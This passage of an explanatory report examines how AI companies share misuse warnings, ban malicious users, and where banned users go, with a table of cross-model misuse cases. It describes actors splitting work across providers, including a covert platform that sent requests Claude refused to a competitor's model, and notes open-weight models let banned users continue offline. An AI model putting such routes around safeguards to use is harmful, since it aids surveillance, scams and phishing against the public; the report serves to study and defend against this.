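The information sharing grade measures disclosure to the public and governments. Its ten indicators include whether a company publishes the instructions it gives its model, signs international commitments, reports serious incidents and answers the Institute's own survey. None of them measures what a company tells its rivals, so Anthropic's B+ and Meta's D+ don't show whether either company warns its rivals about jailbreaks.

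All four members that the panel graded did better than every non-member, but membership is a poor explanation for the gap. The Forum requires a record of safety work before a company can join, so it selects companies that would do well anyway. Among the members, Meta scored much closer to the non-members than to Google.

The Institute's evidence on cooperation is less encouraging. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Companies have continued to share warnings, though. A company gives up little by sending a warning compared with pausing, so it can share warnings even while competition discourages it from pausing.

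### Where banned users go

A ban protects the public only if the banned user can't do the same thing elsewhere. Published cases from 2025 and 2026 often involve several companies' models, as the table shows.

| Case | What the first company saw | What another model did, or was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Probable Chinese surveillance project, OpenAI, February 2025 | Sales pitches, translation and code repairs on ChatGPT | Analyse social media posts, apparently with Meta's Llama |
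| Probable Russian influence operation, OpenAI, October 2025 | Instructions for videos, written by ChatGPT | Make the videos |
| Chinese-language phishing group, Axios, October 2025 | Research and planning on ChatGPT | Run the phishing on DeepSeek |
| Covert platform for life scientists, Anthropic, September 2026 | Requests that Claude would accept | Answer the rest, on a competitor's model |

OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 16 November 2026 covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI tools.

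These people were using several models for different jobs. There is less evidence of people moving to a new provider after a ban. The Russian operation had returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI acted against it, so it didn't need another provider. The Kenyan case comes closer to showing such a move, since OpenAI reported a returning user and Anthropic then found one on Claude. But neither company has said whether the user went to Claude because of OpenAI's ban or had been using both all along.

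Tips between companies can at least lead to more bans. Meta gave OpenAI a lead in 2025, and OpenAI closed a group of ChatGPT accounts that may have belonged to a scam run from Cambodia. In another case, OpenAI passed findings about a Cambodian scam to Meta, which traced it to a new compound. Meta acted mainly as the owner of Facebook and Instagram, although it also develops AI. It is unclear from the descriptions of these cases whether the scammers stopped.

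The clearest measured result came from sharing with security firms, not rival developers. OpenAI found that probable North Korean hackers had pasted in code containing the web addresses of unknown malware. It submitted the addresses to a public scanning service and reported that several firms' products now reliably detect the files. This makes potential victims safer from those files even if the hackers switch to another AI model, which banning the hackers' accounts would not do.

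Open-weight models make bans less effective. The surveillance project's code most often called a small version of Llama through Ollama, a program people commonly use to run models on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't see whether or where anyone had used the code. If the project ran Llama on its own machines, it could still do that part of its work after the ban. Sorting social media posts doesn't require a frontier model, so the project may have lost little more than some help with its code when it lost ChatGPT.

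A ban should matter more for harder work, such as finding unknown flaws in software, where the strongest models are far ahead. Apart from one distillation case, Anthropic found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in the operations it described in September. The stronger safeguards may have kept people out, but Fable 5 had been available to the public for only about two months of the period, and Anthropic could describe only misuse it had detected.

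A ban also stops the developer from seeing what the user is doing. OpenAI learned of the surveillance tool only because its makers asked ChatGPT to fix its code. If they switched to a local model for that as well, no AI company would see the next version. A developer that expects this has another reason to delay a ban while it collects what information it can, as Alder did overnight.
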